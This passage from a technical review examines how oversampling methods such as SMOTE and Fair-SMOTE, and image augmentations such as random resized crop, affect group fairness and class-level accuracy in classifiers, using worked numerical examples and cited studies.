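This distortion is plausibly worse for small groups, although the evidence is indirect. SMOTE would have to generate about 728 synthetic records of high-earning women from 336 real ones. Where women are few, a record's nearest neighbour may be a rather different woman, or a man, so the new point may fall where high-earning women do not actually occur. The model would then overstate the probability that real women near that point are high earners, and a single correction for the whole population would not fix this. Intharah and colleagues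 mention that oversampling could reduce fairness by miscalibrating the model differently across groups, but they do not present this as an established finding.

An overall calibration check can miss it. If a model's probabilities are on average 6 points too high for women and 3 points too low for men, and there are twice as many men as women, its average prediction for the whole population is exactly right.

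## Balancing by group as well as by class

To change the odds ratio between men and women, a procedure has to use each person's sex. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed such a procedure, Fair-SMOTE, in the same paper where they tested plain SMOTE on Adult.

### How Fair-SMOTE works

Fair-SMOTE first divides the training data into cells, one for each combination of group and class. In the 10,000 Adult rows from the earlier example, the largest cell holds 4,560 low-earning men. Fair-SMOTE brings the other three up to that size by adding 2,496 high-earning men, 4,224 high-earning women and 1,520 low-earning women.

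To make a new row, Fair-SMOTE picks a real row at random from the cell and finds that row's two nearest neighbours within the cell. It builds the new row column by column. For a text column such as occupation, it takes the value from one of the three rows at random. For a numerical column, it usually moves the first row's value by a multiple of the difference between the two neighbours. A new row for a high-earning woman therefore draws only on the rows of other high-earning women, whereas plain SMOTE may blend a woman's row with a man's. Chakraborty and colleagues say their method changes all the variables by the same amount and so preserves the associations between them. But in their pseudocode, each column is changed or left alone independently of the others, so a new row can combine one woman's occupation with another's marital status.

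Fair-SMOTE's last step deletes rows using a test based on situation testing, a legal technique in which a man and a woman with nearly equal qualifications apply for the same job. Fair-SMOTE trains a logistic regression on the balanced data and predicts the outcome for every row. It then swaps male and female in every row, predicts again, and deletes the rows whose prediction has changed. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 11% of the rows in Adult failed this test for sex and 3% for race. The highest failure rate across their datasets was 19%, for age in the bank-marketing data. Because of these deletions, the final cells are only roughly equal in size.

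These are the results for sex in Adult with logistic regression, beside the earlier figures for the original data and SMOTE:

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| SMOTE | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

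SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE both find about 70% of the high earners and mistake a quarter of the low earners for high earners. Because they predict high income about equally readily, a change in the overall threshold can't explain why SMOTE has a gap of 33 points and Fair-SMOTE a gap of 3. The comparison also suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from balancing the classes rather than the sexes. Among 10,000 people, Fair-SMOTE finds about 700 more high earners than the original model but wrongly adds nearly 1,400 low earners. SMOTE, which balances only the classes, is slightly less accurate still.

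The result also holds for other models. Across all the datasets and three kinds of model, Fair-SMOTE had a smaller equal opportunity difference than SMOTE in 33 of 36 comparisons and tied in the other three. The statistical parity difference fell less in the random forest, from 0.17 to 0.10, and in the support vector machine, from 0.14 to 0.08.

### How far to fill the cells

The odds ratio can also be 1 when the four cells are not all equal. In *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022) propose Fair Oversampling, which equalises the classes within each sex but leaves the numbers of men and women unequal. In *On Improving Fairness of AI Models with Synthetic Minority Oversampling Techniques*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Clifton (2023) add examples to only one cell. In the Adult dataset, they add high-earning women until high earners are as common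 among women as among men.

Applied to the same 10,000 rows, the procedures give these training sets:

| Procedure | High-earning men | High-earning women | Low-earning men | Low-earning women | Growth in high-earning women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,064 | 336 | 4,560 | 3,040 | – |
| Class oversampling | 6,536 | 1,064 | 4,560 | 3,040 | 3.2 times |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2,064 | 1,376 | 4,560 | 3,040 | 4.1 times |
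| Fair Oversampling | 4,560 | 3,040 | 4,560 | 3,040 | 9.0 times |
| Fair-SMOTE, before deletions | 4,560 | 4,560 | 4,560 | 4,560 | 13.6 times |

The last three all give an odds ratio of 1. If they used plain copies, they would again shift the threshold of a well-specified logistic regression with sex as an input, but by a different amount for each sex. Fair Oversampling and Fair-SMOTE would both multiply a man's odds of high income by 2.2 and a woman's by 9.0, whatever their other features. Only the intercept and the weight on sex would change. A threshold of 50% in the new model would then be equivalent to thresholds of 31% for men and 10% for women in the original, which are the shares of high earners in each sex.

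If this is roughly what happens in practice, a method that changes the proportions without creating rows should close the gap just as well. Dablain and colleagues tested one such method, Reweighing, which gives each of the four cells a weight. In logistic regression on Adult, the gap in true positive rates was 0.319 on the original data, 0.270 with SMOTE, 0.015 with Fair Oversampling and 0.017 with Reweighing. Fair Oversampling had a higher average of true positive and true negative rates than Reweighing, at 0.735 against 0.694. On this evidence, the improvement in fairness comes mostly from the new proportions and little from the synthetic rows.

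It can also matter which combination of group and class one adds examples to. *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing* (2021), an earlier version of the work by Zhou and colleagues, tested two ways of balancing COMPAS, where 61% of white defendants and 51% of other defendants had the favourable label of not reoffending. Adding favourable examples of other defendants brought both rates to 61%, and adding unfavourable examples of white defendants brought both to 51%. The second method gave less impressive fairness results.

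### A guarantee with little force

Zhou and colleagues also set out to prove that oversampling limits unfairness. They bound the gap between the groups in the share of favourable predictions:

gap ≤ ½D + 2√[(d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m].

D is twice the largest gap that any model of the chosen type could produce between samples of the two groups. The second term allows for chance, where m is the number of people sampled from each group and d measures how flexible the type of model is. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A similar bound on the difference in error rates adds the combined error of the best single model for both groups. Oversampling is meant to make the groups more alike, which would reduce D and tighten both bounds.

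The bound is hard to use, however. If sex is an input, a model could predict high income for every man and no woman, so D is 2 and the bound allows a gap of 100 percentage points. Even if D were zero, the chance term would be 0.21 for a linear model with ten features (d = 11), 10,000 people from each group and δ = 0.05. That is as large as the gap Chakraborty and colleagues found with no augmentation. Synthetic rows do not increase m, because they are not independent draws from the population.

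The proof that oversampling makes the groups more alike is also weak, because it relies on many of the synthetic women having men as their nearest neighbours. Each synthetic woman lies between two real women, who may well be closer. Zhou and colleagues also state their aim in terms of the oversampled group of women, not the real one. Their experiments are better evidence for the method than their theorems.

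### Copying a prejudiced label

A model links men with high income because men in the training data are more likely to have high incomes. Making the cells equal puts half of each sex in each income class. In the balanced data, sex alone then gives no information about income, which removes the main reason for the model to treat the sexes differently. Whether real women benefit depends on whether the labels are right, whether the few women in a small cell represent the rest, whether someone has identified the right groups, and whether the model stays fair when it is used on an unbalanced population.

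Adding examples to fill each combination of group and class addresses only under-representation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) distinguishes this problem from wrong labels and from features that stand in for a protected attribute. Dablain and colleagues state that they assume their labels are correct.

Suppose a company has ratings of 1,000 male candidates, 600 suitable and 400 unsuitable, and of 200 female candidates, half of whom are in fact suitable. Eighty of the women, 40 suitable and 40 not, have taken a career break, and the assessors rated all 80 unsuitable. They rated everyone else correctly. The company now copies records until each combination of sex and rating has 600.

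| | Rated suitable | Rated unsuitable | Share rated suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without a break, original | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Women with a break, original | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| Women without a break, balanced | 600 | 257 | 70% |
| Women with a break, balanced | 0 | 343 | 0% |

The 40 false ratings have become 171. Men and women now have identical rates, so a check by sex shows no disparity, but the gap between women with and without a career break has grown from 50 percentage points to 70.

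The flip test might not remove any of the false ratings. If hardly any men took a career break, a model can reproduce the assessors' prejudice from the break alone. Changing a woman's recorded sex leaves her career break in place, so the prediction stays the same and the row passes. If the model does not have sex as an input, every row passes, however prejudiced the labels are. The Adult dataset has the same problem because it also records whether a person is a husband or a wife, and the flip test changes a wife's recorded sex to male but leaves her recorded as a wife.

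The flip test finds people close enough to the threshold for their sex to change the prediction. It doesn't use their labels, which may be accurate, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe the rows that fail as having biased labels. The test may also work against the balancing. In the logistic regression described above, balancing reduces the weight on being a man by 1.41, the logarithm of the odds ratio. If men's advantage in Adult comes partly through longer hours or different occupations, the original weight may be smaller than 1.41, in which case balancing makes it negative. The flip test then deletes rows in which being a woman raised the prediction, an effect that balancing introduced.

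Some evidence suggests that wrong labels do less harm than this. Zhou and colleagues treated the labels in the Adult dataset as correct, then relabelled a random half of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners. Logistic regression trained on the relabelled data had an equal opportunity difference of −0.67 on test data with the original labels. Oversampling changed this to −0.03 and lowered the average of the true positive and true negative rates only from 0.737 to 0.724.

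This worked because the errors were random. The high-earning women who kept their labels still resembled those who had lost them, so new examples based on the remaining women could replace the lost ones. In the 10,000-row example, the 168 relabelled women would also make up only about 5% of the women labelled as low earners. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a related case, where some positive examples from one group are missing. If 70 of 100 women with similar records are suitable, but two-thirds of those 70 are missing from the data, about 23 remain beside 30 unsuitable women. The model with the fewest errors on these data then rejects all women with such records. Adding examples like the 23 can reverse that. This isn't possible for the women with career breaks, because the assessors left no suitable example to copy.

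### What 336 women can represent

Expanding the 336 real records of high-earning women to 4,560 rows uses each record about 13.6 times. If three of those records contain data-entry errors, about 41 rows may contain them.

The larger cell also makes the data look more precise than they are. If 30% of a random sample of 336 high-earning women work in management, the margin of error for the share among all such women is about 5 percentage points. With 4,560 different women, it would be about 1.3 points. A model trained on the filled cell fits it as if it held 4,560 different women, although the information still comes from 336.

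*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) models each group's error as a curve that falls towards a floor as the number of real samples grows. A team can fit the curve to smaller subsets of its data to predict how much the gap between groups would shrink if it collected more. Collecting data from more people moves a group along this curve, but filling a cell with augmented samples does not.

Zhou and colleagues ran into this limit in the bank-marketing data, where people under 25 are 2.8% of the customers. With a support vector machine or a neural network, neither their method nor any rival method improved fairness much without a significant loss of accuracy. On a medical-expense dataset that needed very many synthetic rows, their support vector machine gave nearly everyone in both groups the unfavourable label.

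Copying images can also fail because a large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, as Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*. The network then makes hardly any errors on either sex in training, whatever the proportions, and the gap in accuracy between the sexes appears only on new images. In the researchers' tests on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as eyeglasses, ordinary oversampling and every other existing fairness method they tried lowered accuracy for the sex that the network already classified less accurately.

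Their own method, g-SMOTE (generalised SMOTE), did raise it slightly by creating more varied faces. It uses a generative network that represents each face as a point in an abstract space. The method takes a face and several of its nearest neighbours with the same label, then picks a random point among them, and the network generates the face at that point. An adaptive version tests the classifier on separate images during training and adds new faces only to the group with the lowest accuracy at the time.

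### Who counts as a group

Whether g-SMOTE reduced the gap between men and women depended on how the researchers defined the groups. One experiment used two groups, men and women, and another used four, splitting each sex by whether the person had the attribute the classifier was predicting. The figures are percentages averaged over 32 attributes.

| Groups and training images | Measure | No augmentation | g-SMOTE | Adaptive g-SMOTE |
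|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 | Equal opportunity difference | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| | Accuracy in worst group | 85.7 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Four groups, 10,000 | Equal opportunity difference | 19.4 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| | Accuracy in worst group | 62.2 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| Four groups, 160,000 | Equal opportunity difference | 22.0 | 21.9 | 12.3 |
| | Accuracy in worst group | 61.7 | 61.8 | 68.1 |

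With two groups, augmentation slightly widened the gap in true positive rates, even when it was aimed at the worse-served sex. Accuracy for a whole sex includes people without the attribute, who are often the majority. A classifier can therefore become more accurate for men by correctly classifying more men without glasses, while still missing men who wear them. With four groups, men with glasses are a separate group, and the adaptive version can add faces where the classifier fails. Overall accuracy fell, from 87.4% to 85.8% with the larger training set. The results have no error bars, so the small increase in the gap with two groups is much weaker evidence than the large decrease with four.

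People also belong to several protected groups at once. Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the Adult dataset by sex, race and class together, which gives eight cells. The statistical parity difference fell from 0.21 to 0.09 for sex and from 0.16 to 0.08 for race. Fair-SMOTE reduced the differences further when it balanced for one attribute at a time, to 0.03 for sex and 0.05 for race.

Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, used SMOTE-NC to balance every combination of outcome and group in data on 4,424 students who had dropped out, graduated or were still enrolled. They then trained a random forest and tested it on real students' records. The table compares their results with and without balancing. The parity gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of students given any one prediction. The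 equalised odds gap is the largest such difference among students with the same true outcome.

| Groups | Parity gap, original | Parity gap, balanced | Equalised odds gap, original | Equalised odds gap, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| International status | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Gender and international status | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The jump to 0.90 is based on very few people. International men are 0.68% of the students, or about 30. Each of the ten test sets contains about three of them, spread over three outcomes, so a single student can move a rate from 0% to 100%. The balancing also relied on few examples of international men, whose cells average about ten students each, while the largest cell probably has well over a thousand. Balancing left the gender gaps almost unchanged, and those figures are more dependable because both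 groups are large.

The number of intersections soon becomes unmanageable, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 of them. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (2023) assumes that positive examples have dropped out of the data at an unknown rate for each group. It uses a small unbiased sample to estimate those rates, which avoids estimating a separate rate for each intersection.

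A team can't balance a dataset by a feature that the dataset doesn't record. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes earlier work that found that balanced datasets weren't enough to prevent biased performance and attributed the remaining bias to such unlabelled features. Some methods try to infer missing groups, but balancing by sex alone doesn't show a team that career breaks matter.

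### Returning to unequal base rates

On balanced data, a useful model can have both equal approval rates and equal error rates for men and women. In the original Adult data, 31% of men and 10% of women are high earners, so the two aims conflict, as they did for the lender in the earlier example.

Fair-SMOTE and Fair Oversampling led to different outcomes in this conflict. With Fair-SMOTE, logistic regression predicted high income at almost the same rate for both sexes and found almost the same share of each sex's high earners. Given the base rates, these figures imply that it mistook about 30% of low-earning women for high earners, against about 22% of low-earning men. With Fair Oversampling, Dablain and colleagues' logistic regression had nearly the same false positive rate for both sexes and nearly the same false negative rate, so it must have predicted high income about 9 percentage points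 more often for men.

With separate thresholds of 31% for men and 10% for women, a model would classify a woman with a 12% chance of high income as a high earner and a man with a 28% chance as a low earner. That may be defensible if the women's recorded incomes understate what the model is supposed to measure. If the records are accurate and the aim is to predict income, the model is wrong more often about women near their threshold.

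The right number of rows to add therefore depends on why the cell was small. If two-thirds of the suitable women are missing at random, tripling the number that remain restores the true proportions, and adding more distorts them. Making all cells the same size ignores the cause and assumes that half of every group belongs in each class. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* uses a small unbiased sample to supply the information needed, but someone has to collect that sample and establish that it is unbiased.

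## Transformations that preserve the label for some classes and not others

Transformations such as cropping or recolouring a photograph alter the examples a model is trained on, whereas oversampling and balancing change how many there are of each kind. A transformation is safe only if the original label is still right afterwards. Practitioners normally choose one transformation for a whole dataset, although it may suit some classes much better than others.

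### When the label survives

Let f* be the true labelling, a function that gives the correct label for any image. A transformation T with strength α preserves the label of an image x if

f*(T_α(x)) = f*(x).

Whether a transformation preserves a label depends on the image and on the strength of the transformation, so the same transformation can preserve the labels of one class but not those of another. Mirroring turns a "b" into a "d" but leaves a bus recognizable as a bus. A tight crop of a zebra still shows stripes, but an equally tight crop of a dining table may show only a plate.

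Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, prove a theorem about what happens when the condition fails. Let f_θ be the trained model and y the correct label of each original training image x. The sums below run over the training images, and E is the average over the strengths used in training. Suppose that

Σ E‖y − f*(T_α(x))‖² > 0 and Σ E‖y − f_θ(T_α(x))‖² = 0.

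The inequality means that the label y is no longer correct for some transformed images. The equation means that the model still outputs y for all of them. The model is therefore wrong about those images. This gives the theorem's conclusion that f_θ differs from f*, which is what "biased" means here. For example, a model that has perfectly fitted mirrored "b"s labelled "b" will also classify a "d" of that shape as "b".

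Bias here means a built-in statistical error and doesn't involve groups of people. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it assumes a perfect fit, which may be impossible. If a mirrored "b" and a real "d" are the same picture with different labels, no model can fit both. The model has to compromise, and the theorem doesn't show which letter it will classify less accurately.

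One approach is to change the label along with the image, as mixup does. Another is to lower the model's confidence in the label as the transformation gets stronger, so that a very tight crop of a car counts as only partly a car. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) extended the second approach from crops to other strong transformations. This helped when a single transformation dominated training, but not when training combined many.

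### Random resized crop

Most of the evidence concerns random resized crop, a standard transformation for training image classifiers. For an image h pixels high and w pixels wide, the procedure randomly draws the share s of the image's area to keep and a width-to-height ratio r between 3/4 and 4/3. It cuts a rectangle √(shwr) pixels wide and √(shw/r) pixels high from a random place in the image, then resizes it to the network's fixed input size.

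The lower limit on s determines how strong the cropping is. A limit of 100% means essentially no cropping. The usual limit is 8%, and a crop that small from a 400 × 300 photograph measures about 113 × 85 pixels. Since s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 8% and 100%, about a quarter of the crops keep less than 31% of the image.

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021), cropping raised the average ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, from 63.5% to about 70%. But about 12% of the 1,000 classes did worse with cropping, some by as much as 22 percentage points. The 12% is probably an overestimate, because it comes from comparing single training runs, and some classes will do worse by chance.

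Bouchacourt and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which classes lost accuracy, but they found that images vary in different ways in different classes. They transformed one image of a class and measured whether a trained network then represented it as more similar to another image of that class. Each class had some transformation that increased similarity, but no single transformation increased it in every class. Rotation increased it for fabrics such as velvet and wool, which makes sense because cloth has no right way up.

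### Losses behind a rising average

Balestriero and colleagues then measured the losses with many more runs, training ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, with crop limits from 100% down to 8% and averaging 20 runs at each setting. As the crops got stronger, average accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the network got about 11 more of the 50 barn spiders wrong. Averaging 20 runs removes most of the random variation from training, but every run is tested on the same 50 images, so a few wrong labels could distort the result for the class.

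To explain the losses, Balestriero and colleagues tested six trained networks on cropped images. On average, the networks began to fail when a crop kept less than about 30% of the image. Some classes remained recognisable at 8%, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. Using the same crop setting for every class would therefore leave some classes with many more usable training images than others, even if the original dataset was balanced. The test uses the networks' predictions to determine whether a label still applies to a crop, and those predictions may be wrong.

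The harm can also carry over to a different task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a final linear layer to identify species in iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class was 70% when the original network had been trained without cropping and 30% when it had been trained with cropping. This result shows how large the effect can be, but a single class can't establish how common it is. Still, a team that downloads a pretrained network inherits the effects of augmentation choices it may not know about.

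### Why augmentation is not the only cause

Destroyed labels do not seem to be the whole explanation, because a method that leaves images alone can also affect classes unevenly. Balestriero and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large coefficients in the network. As they increased it, some classes gained accuracy and others lost it, much as with cropping. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had similar effects.

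So part of the harm may come from regularizing the model at all. Some classes need a more flexible model than others, and a team that chooses the regularization strength by average accuracy will choose badly for a few of them. Replacing augmentation with weight decay might only move the drop in accuracy to different classes.

Balestriero and colleagues also found that, at 95% confidence, cropping failed to improve 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50 and weight decay failed to improve 30.3%. These figures include classes whose accuracy did not change, so weight decay did not necessarily harm more classes than cropping did.

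Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) likewise argue in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* that unequal accuracy between classes is a general problem that augmentation can worsen but does not create. They compared ResNet-50 trained with and without cropping on five datasets. On ImageNet, ordinary training with cropping narrowed the range of class accuracies by 3 percentage points. On the four smaller datasets, the range widened by 0.5 to 1 point, which is within the variation they report.

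These results are compatible with the barn spider result, because the range of class accuracies can narrow when the weakest classes gain, even if another class loses 22 points. Cropping therefore reduced bias on ImageNet as measured by that range, but it seriously harmed accuracy on particular classes.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy gives more weight during training to the classes the model currently gets wrong most often. It works with or without augmentation, but the benefit on ImageNet was small. Averaged over eight crop settings, accuracy on the worst tenth of classes rose from 35.9% to 36.7%.

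### Better labels, smaller losses

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) examines how many of the reported losses were real mistakes. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if the picture shows several objects or two class names mean almost the same thing. Other researchers had already relabelled the validation images by having models propose labels and people check them. In the new set, an image can have several correct labels, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

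Kirichenko and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 models at each of ten crop strengths and measured their accuracy with both the original and the new labels. On the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points under those labels and 1 point under the new ones. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 under the original labels to 37 under the new ones, and no class lost more than 11 points under the new labels.

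In the most striking case, the barn spider, accuracy in these models fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

However, the 1-point figure covers classes chosen for their losses under the old labels, so it understates the harm to the 37 classes that still lose more than 4 points. Kirichenko and colleagues warn against concluding that augmentation does no harm. They excluded animals because those labels are especially unreliable, and sorted the confusions that became more common under strong cropping into four types.

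| Type of confusion | Example | Share of confusions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar but distinct objects | Frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that often appear together | Academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Nearly identical classes | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 16% |
| Unrelated objects | Bath towel and pillow | 10% |

It matters little if a model confuses "sunglass" with "sunglasses", but confusing a frying pan with a wok is an error. So is calling a mortarboard on its own an academic gown, which a model can learn when cropping a graduate's photograph leaves only the hat but keeps the label "academic gown".

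### Correcting the class that causes the confusion

The remaining harm arises when cropping makes images of one class look like images of another. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a small crop of a car may show only a wheel, but it keeps the label "car" even though that label no longer fits. The model therefore learns to predict "car" when shown a wheel, and accuracy on the wheel class falls.

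This helps explain why Balestriero and colleagues couldn't protect the harmed classes by cropping only images from the classes that benefited. The harmed classes still lost accuracy at about the same pace as before. The team suggested that cropping the other 95% or more of the classes constrained the whole network almost as much as cropping all of them. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy on the 50 harmed classes fell from 53.9% to 43.0%.

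The remedy can backfire. Suppose one pass through the training data includes 150 close-ups of wheels that the model cannot tell apart, 60 from the wheel class and 90 cropped from images of cars. The model's best prediction for each is "car", the more common label.

| Cropping policy | Close-ups labelled "wheel" | Close-ups labelled "car" | Share labelled "wheel" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
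| Strong cropping for both | 60 | 90 | 40% | Car |
| No cropping of wheel pictures | 20 | 90 | 18% | Car |
| Weaker cropping of car pictures | 60 | 30 | 67% | Wheel |

Not cropping the wheel pictures removes correctly labeled close-ups but keeps the misleading ones cropped from car pictures. The wheel class also loses the variety that makes augmentation useful. Weakening the cropping of car pictures instead removes the misleading close-ups, and it need not harm the car class much, because most test photographs of cars show more than a wheel.

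Kirichenko and colleagues applied this idea to ImageNet. For each class, they counted the false positives, meaning images of other classes that the model assigned to it. They then weakened cropping only for the classes where strong cropping had increased this count the most. To avoid missing too many images that did belong to a class, they chose the cropping strength that gave that class the fewest false positives and missed images combined. The figures below are accuracies under the original labels.

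| Cropping policy | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard limit of 8% for every class | 53.9% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Milder limit of 60% for every class | 59.1% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| No cropping for the harmed classes | 43.0% | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| Weaker cropping for 10 classes with more false positives | 55.0% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| Weaker cropping for 50 classes with more false positives | 56.3% | 77.8% | 76.7% |

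Changing the cropping strength for 50 classes gave the harmed classes nearly half the accuracy gain that milder cropping for every class would have, and it lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points instead of 2.1. Under the improved labels, adjusting the strength for 30 classes also raised accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes from 70.7% to 72.3%.

The gains may be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the policy and to test it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training models at many augmentation strengths before the final one. When they applied an adjusted policy to a fully trained model for five more passes through the data, accuracy on the harmed classes fell slightly, to 53.4%.

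A team that looks only at each class's accuracy can see that the model misclassifies wheels, but not that it labels them as cars, because accuracy on cars may be excellent. The team also needs to check which labels the model gives the misclassified wheels.

Class size also matters, but it is a poor guide to how strongly to augment a class. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer training images than the rest, and 21% of them were among the classes that strong cropping affected most. In the wheel example, a smaller wheel class would supply fewer correctly labelled close-ups, so the model would more easily learn the competing label. *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (2025) proposes transforming rare classes more aggressively, setting the strength by the number of examples. This makes their training images more varied, but it does not account for which classes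 resemble one another. Strongly cropping a rare class could make its labels wrong or lead the model to apply them to images of a similar class.

### Other datasets and newer networks

In *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, Angelakis and Rass (2024) found large differences between classes on three sets of small images, using four runs per setting. In Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when crops removed about 10% of each side, and was near zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals was still rising with the 10% crop and peaked at 99.4% with a 36% crop.

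Ordinary cropping is less dangerous than these collapses suggest. Angelakis and Rass used a single crop size throughout each training run and then tested on whole images, so a network trained on the tightest crops had never been trained on a whole coat. Random resized crop normally includes some nearly complete images, which makes such a collapse less likely.

The effect of cropping also depends on the network. Angelakis and Rass found that Swin, a vision transformer that processes images as small patches, kept its accuracy on coats until crops removed about 30% of each side, compared with 23% for ResNet-50. They tested Swin only on Fashion-MNIST. On ImageNet, Balestriero and colleagues found that cropping improved accuracy on all but 1.0% of classes for a small vision transformer and all but 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

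However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that strong cropping harmed a similar set of classes in another small vision transformer, ViT-S. Weakening the cropping of just ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. They also found that other transformations increased confusion between related classes. RandAugment, which applies random changes of colour and geometry, raised ViT-S's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points.

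All these class-level experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used networks that are small by current standards. They are best read as evidence of a mechanism, since their percentages may not apply to today's models. Another reason for caution is that the best crop strength depends on the length of training, as *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop* (Chou, 2026) found by training 522 ViT-S models on ImageNet. With 30 passes through the data, the best limit tested was 25%, the mildest, while with 300 passes it was 5% or lower. These results are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether longer training also changes which classes lose accuracy.

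Chou also found that two widely used software libraries crop differently at the same setting. PyTorch draws every permitted area with equal probability, while the standard TensorFlow version draws small areas more often. With a minimum area of 5%, roughly 21% of PyTorch's crops and 36% of TensorFlow's keep less than a quarter of the image. Two teams that report the same minimum may therefore expose their classes to quite different amounts of label loss.

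### From objects to people

The classes in these experiments are spiders, wheels and frying pans, so poor accuracy on wheels is not evidence that augmentation harms social groups such as women or an ethnic minority. In most fairness problems, group membership is separate from the label. For example, a classifier might detect skin disease in people with light and dark skin, and both groups include healthy and sick people.

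The same mechanism would harm one of these groups only if a transformation made another group's images resemble that group's images while carrying a different label, and did so often enough to change the model's answers for real members of the group. Suppose a team trains a classifier to detect inflamed skin and randomly alters the colours of its photographs. Some pictures of inflamed light skin might come out looking like healthy brown skin but keep the label "inflamed". The classifier could then raise false alarms for healthy people with brown skin. The remedy would be to alter the pictures of light skin less. Removing the transformation from pictures of brown skin could make the problem worse.

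A transformation could also cause harm without this overlap if it destroyed the label more often in one group. In a dataset for training a wavy-hair classifier, a crop of the lower face and shoulders may still show long hair but miss short hair. If the women in the dataset mostly have longer hair than the men, more of the men's crops would be labeled for hair that they no longer show.

Experiments on data about people are needed to show how common such effects are, and recent results are encouraging. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared methods on seven image datasets, six of which record characteristics such as sex, race, age or skin type. A combination of augmentations consistently reduced gaps between groups without lowering accuracy. Most methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat ordinary training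 with well-chosen settings. Weight decay had relatively little effect on fairness, although in earlier experiments it considerably changed the accuracy of ImageNet classes.

Tan and colleagues measured gaps between groups within a task, so their results do not rule out harm when classes are associated with particular groups. Overskirts were among the three ImageNet classes that lost the most accuracy under the original labels, and the networks increasingly misclassified them as hoopskirts and gowns. If women wear most of the overskirts in a photo collection, most of those errors will be on pictures of women, even if the classifier treats men and women in overskirts alike.

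## Transformations and the features a model relies on

A transformation can change how a model recognises a class even when every label stays correct. If a classifier is trained on buses and their mirror images, the direction a bus faces no longer helps to identify it, so the model relies less on direction and relatively more on windows and wheels. This is harmless because direction was irrelevant. But some transformations damage the features that should determine the label, and the model then relies more on the remaining features, which may be spurious.

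### A cow on sand

Suppose a team trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape is the genuine feature, and it indicates the right animal in 95% of whole photographs. The ground is the spurious feature, with 90% of the cows standing on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. If the two features err independently, a logistic regression in effect multiplies their odds. For a cow on sand, the shape gives odds of 19 to 1 for "cow" and the sand gives 9 to 1 against. The combined odds are about 2.1 to 1 for "cow", so the model classifies the photograph correctly.

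The team then replaces every training picture with a tight crop. Every crop shows some ground, but only 40% show a recognisable animal, and in the rest the shape feature is no better than chance. Shape now indicates the right animal in 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68% of training pictures, or odds of about 2.1 to 1. The odds for the ground are still 9 to 1, so the model mistakes a cow on sand for a camel.

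Blurring could do the opposite. If it hides the difference between grass and sand in 60% of the pictures but leaves the animal's outline clear, the ground's odds fall to 1.9 to 1.

| Training pictures | Odds from shape | Odds from ground | Odds of "cow" for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Tightly cropped | 2.1 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Blurred | 19 | 1.9 | 9.8 |

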